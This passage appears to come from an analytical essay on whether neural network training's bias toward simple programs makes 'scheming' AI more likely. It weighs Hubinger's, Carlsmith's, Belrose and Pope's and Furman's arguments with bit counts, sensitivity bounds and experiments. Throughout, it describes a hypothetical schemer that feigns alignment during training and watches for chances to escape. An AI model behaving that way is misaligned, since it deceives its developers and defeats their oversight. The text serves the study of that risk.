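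He defines simplicity as the length of the code needed to write down the network's algorithm, a form of description length. The argument also requires that training favours short code. Hubinger leans slightly toward the view that training runs converge on the same simple solution whatever path they take, and cites work by Mingard and colleagues that compares gradient descent with random draws of the weights. On images and text, however, that work compares only the labels that networks give to chosen examples, so its results could not distinguish a schemer from an honest system that gives the same answers.

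### Code length and parameter cost

In *Scheming AIs*, Carlsmith (2023) distinguishes several meanings of "simple" in arguments about deceptive AI. "Re-writing simplicity" is the length of the network's algorithm when rewritten as a program in a language such as Python, so it depends on the language chosen. "Parameter simplicity" is the number of parameters the network uses to encode the algorithm. Carlsmith mostly uses parameter simplicity because parameters are a resource that training has to allocate.

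He warns against a third usage, "trivial simplicity", in which a hypothesis counts as simple just because it is probable. Simple hypotheses are then more probable by definition, so their simplicity can't explain why they are probable. Calling a pattern simple because a network learned it early has the same flaw.

Parameter counts can also represent either simplicity or speed. Scimeca and colleagues used the size of the smallest network that could fit a feature to approximate Kolmogorov complexity. Hubinger uses the smallest network that fits the data to represent a preference for fast programs, since a smaller network does less computation. He points to translation models in which the smallest network that fitted the training data did worst on new data, and infers that a preference for fast programs generalises badly. If network size measured simplicity instead, the same result would count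 against a preference for simple programs. Carlsmith's notion differs from both because an algorithm may use only a small part of a network.

Carlsmith describes two ways simplicity could affect the outcome of training. In the one he finds more convincing, a goal that takes fewer parameters to represent leaves more for other work, so the system earns more reward. This doesn't require a simplicity bias, because the simpler system performs better. In the other, training favours the simpler of two systems that perform equally well. As evidence, he cites the finding that random networks tend to compute compressible functions, though he says he has not looked into it in depth. He suspects that the theoretical bound behind it is almost trivial, because the most probable members of any probability distribution can be given short codes. He considers the measurements with Lempel-Ziv complexity more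 substantive.

### What is a saving of 50 bits worth?

Carlsmith also estimates how much a schemer would save. Suppose that a model with a trillion parameters devotes at most 1% of them to concepts as complex as honesty, and knows at least 10,000 such concepts. On average, each takes up at most

10^12 × 0.01 / 10^4 = 10^6 parameters

The concepts a model needs to represent what its developers want take up a millionth of its parameters. But a schemer needs these concepts too, because it has to know what its developers want in order to play along. It saves only the parameters needed to turn a concept into a goal. If the model has 2^50 concepts, 50 bits are enough to give each one its own number. At one parameter per bit, the schemer saves at most about 50 of the model's trillion parameters, or one in 20 billion.

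Carlsmith concludes that the advantage may be very small, which follows if a shorter goal helps only by freeing parameters. If training instead favoured programs in proportion to 2^(−length), a saving of 50 bits would make the schemer 2^50 (about 10^15) times as probable as its rival. The same saving could therefore matter very little or a great deal, depending on how simplicity affects training. Hubinger says it is unclear how many bits separate the two kinds of system, and contrasts a gap of 10 bits, which developers might overcome easily, with one of 10,000.

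The figure of 10^15 is fragile, though, because switching programming languages can change description lengths by more than 50 bits. Training can also overcome a large initial disadvantage. In Carlsmith's illustration, schemer-like goals outnumber the others by 2^100 to one, but if each training step halves the set of candidates, 100 extra steps cancel the imbalance. This works only if schemers do at least slightly worse in training, since otherwise the extra steps wouldn't tend to remove them.

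Carlsmith thinks schemers might do worse because they have extra reasoning to do. A schemer must work out that playing along serves its goal, and keep checking whether it can stop playing along and pursue that goal openly. In a network that performs fewer than 10,000 steps in sequence, a ten-step decision uses more than 0.1% of them, a far larger share than one parameter in 20 billion. He thinks the extra reasoning probably hurts a schemer more than having a simpler goal helps it. The comparison is rough, since training might store the conclusion "do well in training" directly in the weights, which would take fewer steps but more parameters.

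### Counting goals and counting programs

A related argument relies on the number of possible goals rather than their simplicity. Almost any long-term goal could motivate scheming, while an honest system needs a fairly specific goal, so there are more possible schemers than honest systems. *Counting Arguments in AI Safety* (2026) gives the general form: if a space holds many more Xs than Ys, we should expect an X unless we have a strong reason to expect a Y. A simplicity bias could be such a reason.

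*Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* (Belrose and Pope, 2024) answers with a parallel case. A network learned to add four-digit numbers from 992 examples. Nearly all the functions that fit those examples give wrong answers elsewhere, so the same reasoning predicts that the network will fail on new sums. But such networks do generalise, which refutes the assumption that every function that fits the data is equally likely.

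A commenter on their essay replied that counting and simplicity are two sides of the same coin. Suppose it takes L bits to write a program that pursues some long-term goal, and k more bits to say which. If each program has a weight of 2^(−length), the 2^k possible programs have a combined weight of

2^k × 2^(−(L + k)) = 2^(−L)

This is the weight of a single L-bit program with the goal left unspecified. Counting programs in this way does not predict that networks will fail at addition, because the program for addition is short. The reply fixes the counting argument, but it assumes that training favours programs roughly as choosing program text at random would. The closest evidence for this assumption is the prior over functions on seven bits.

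Belrose and Pope also parody the simplicity argument. They say that a network that overfits could return a constant everywhere outside its training set, and that a constant function is simpler than addition. But the overfitting program has the longer description, because it has to store 992 answers. Each answer takes about 14.3 bits, since there are 19,999 possible sums, so the list takes about 14,000 bits, far more than a program for addition needs. A schemer has no such list to store, so the parody does not refute Hubinger's argument.

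### The case against scheming from frequency and depth

Belrose and Pope object, as Carlsmith does, that "simple" can become just another word for "likely". They argue instead from biases that researchers have observed in networks, such as the preference for low-frequency functions. They think this preference would make scheming less likely, because a schemer must change its behaviour dramatically when subtle cues indicate that it can escape.

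Rahaman and colleagues' experiments support a bias toward slow waves, but a rare change in behaviour adds little to a function's average frequency. For functions of n bits, average frequency equals average sensitivity. Changing the output at one input affects n pairs of neighbouring inputs, and each pair counts twice in the total. If two functions differ on a share q of the inputs, their average sensitivities therefore differ by at most

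2nq

With 1,000 bits and a difference on one input in a million, the limit is 0.002. A bias toward low average frequency would therefore barely reduce the chance of a schemer that waits for a rare opportunity. The argument depends on a bias against abrupt change anywhere, which is closer to a bias toward low maximum sensitivity. It also depends on the cues being small changes in the input, but the evidence of a real opportunity might fill many pages of text.

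Their other argument is that deep networks behave like collections of shallower ones, which would have trouble with long chains of if-then reasoning. Shaw and colleagues' parity results, in which transformers seemed to favour few layers over few rules, fit both this argument and Carlsmith's view of the costs. But a model that writes out intermediate steps can reason for longer than its number of layers alone would allow, so a preference for few layers may matter less.

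### From measured functions to goals

The closest measurements differ from what each argument describes:

| Argument | Notion of "simple" | Closest measurements |
|---|---|---|
| Hubinger: a schemer can have a shorter goal | Length of the code for a goal | Lempel-Ziv scores of functions on seven bits |
| Carlsmith: the saving may be tiny | Parameters needed to turn a concept into a goal | Smallest ResNet20 that can fit colour, scale, shape or orientation |
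| Belrose and Pope: abrupt changes are hard to learn | Low function frequency | Waves fitted by ReLU networks and oscillating labels on CIFAR-10 |
| Belrose and Pope: long chains of reasoning are hard to learn | Few steps in sequence | Transformers trained on parity |

The measurements describe functions and features, but a goal is part of an algorithm. Many algorithms compute the same function, so even an exact complexity score for the network's function would not determine the length of a goal inside the network.

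The goal may also not be a distinct part of the program, in which case Hubinger's three-part sum has no separate term for it. Belrose and Pope expect AI systems to learn many habits that depend on context, which people may or may not describe as a goal. Carlsmith takes a similar possibility seriously, and Hubinger presents his sum as a simplified picture that real models may not match.

Experiments with the video game CoinRun come closer to a competition between goals. An agent trained on levels where the coin was always at the right-hand edge learned to go right instead of seeking the coin. Langosco and colleagues found in 2023 that moving the coin in a couple of percent of the training levels was enough to fix this, so a little data easily outweighed whatever made going right easier to learn. But in a case of scheming, every training example fits both the intended goal and the schemer's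 own, because the schemer, unlike a CoinRun agent, reasons about its training and deliberately gives the right answers.

A direct test of Hubinger's argument would vary the length of one goal while keeping behaviour in training the same, then check which goal the trained system pursued. Such a test could check an odd prediction that Carlsmith points out. If training strongly favoured the shortest goal and the path training took did not matter, a system trained only to collect gold coins might end up with the goal of maximising hydrogen, if that were the simplest goal. He doubts this. If concepts that matter in training become simpler to use as goals, that also favours the goal the developers intended.

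### Could a preference for short programs carry over?

The gap between bit functions and goals would matter less if networks were generally biased toward short programs. In *Deep learning as program synthesis*, Furman (2026) proposes that deep learning works because it searches for simple algorithms, built from reusable parts, that explain the data. On this view, training is a practical method similar to Solomonoff induction, an ideal method that considers every program consistent with the data and gives shorter ones more weight. A goal inside a large model is part of its program, so the same bias could favour a goal with a shorter description.

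Furman's main example is a small transformer that learned to add two numbers and take the remainder after dividing by 113. It trained on about 30% of the possible pairs and first memorised their answers. Much later, its accuracy on the other pairs rose from chance to nearly perfect within a few thousand training steps. By then, it placed each number at an angle on a circle, added the angles, and checked which answer matched. Researchers found each part of this method in the weights and confirmed what each part did by disabling it. Memorising the training answers takes about 26,000 bits (3,800 answers at 6.8 bits each), so the circular method probably has a much shorter description.

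This supports the hypothesis, but the network learned the memorised solution before the shorter program. The evidence also isn't specific to description length, since Vasudeva and colleagues found that sensitivity falls during the same kind of transition. Furman's other main example is an image classifier that detects dog heads by combining detectors for eyes, snouts, fur and tongues, and reuses simpler detectors across many categories. Reuse makes a program more compact, but the example includes no measure of the program's length. Furman acknowledges that the evidence does not establish a consistent bias toward simplicity.

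The essay prompted a debate about how far the comparison with Solomonoff induction holds. A universal preference for short programs does not easily explain why the choice of architecture affects generalisation so much. Another difficulty is that short programs can generate pseudorandom functions, but gradient descent almost never finds those programs from examples. The preference may therefore apply only to programs that gradient descent can reach. Hubinger's argument also requires the preference to be sensitive to a difference of perhaps 50 bits between goals, and strong enough to outweigh the disadvantage of the schemer's extra reasoning.
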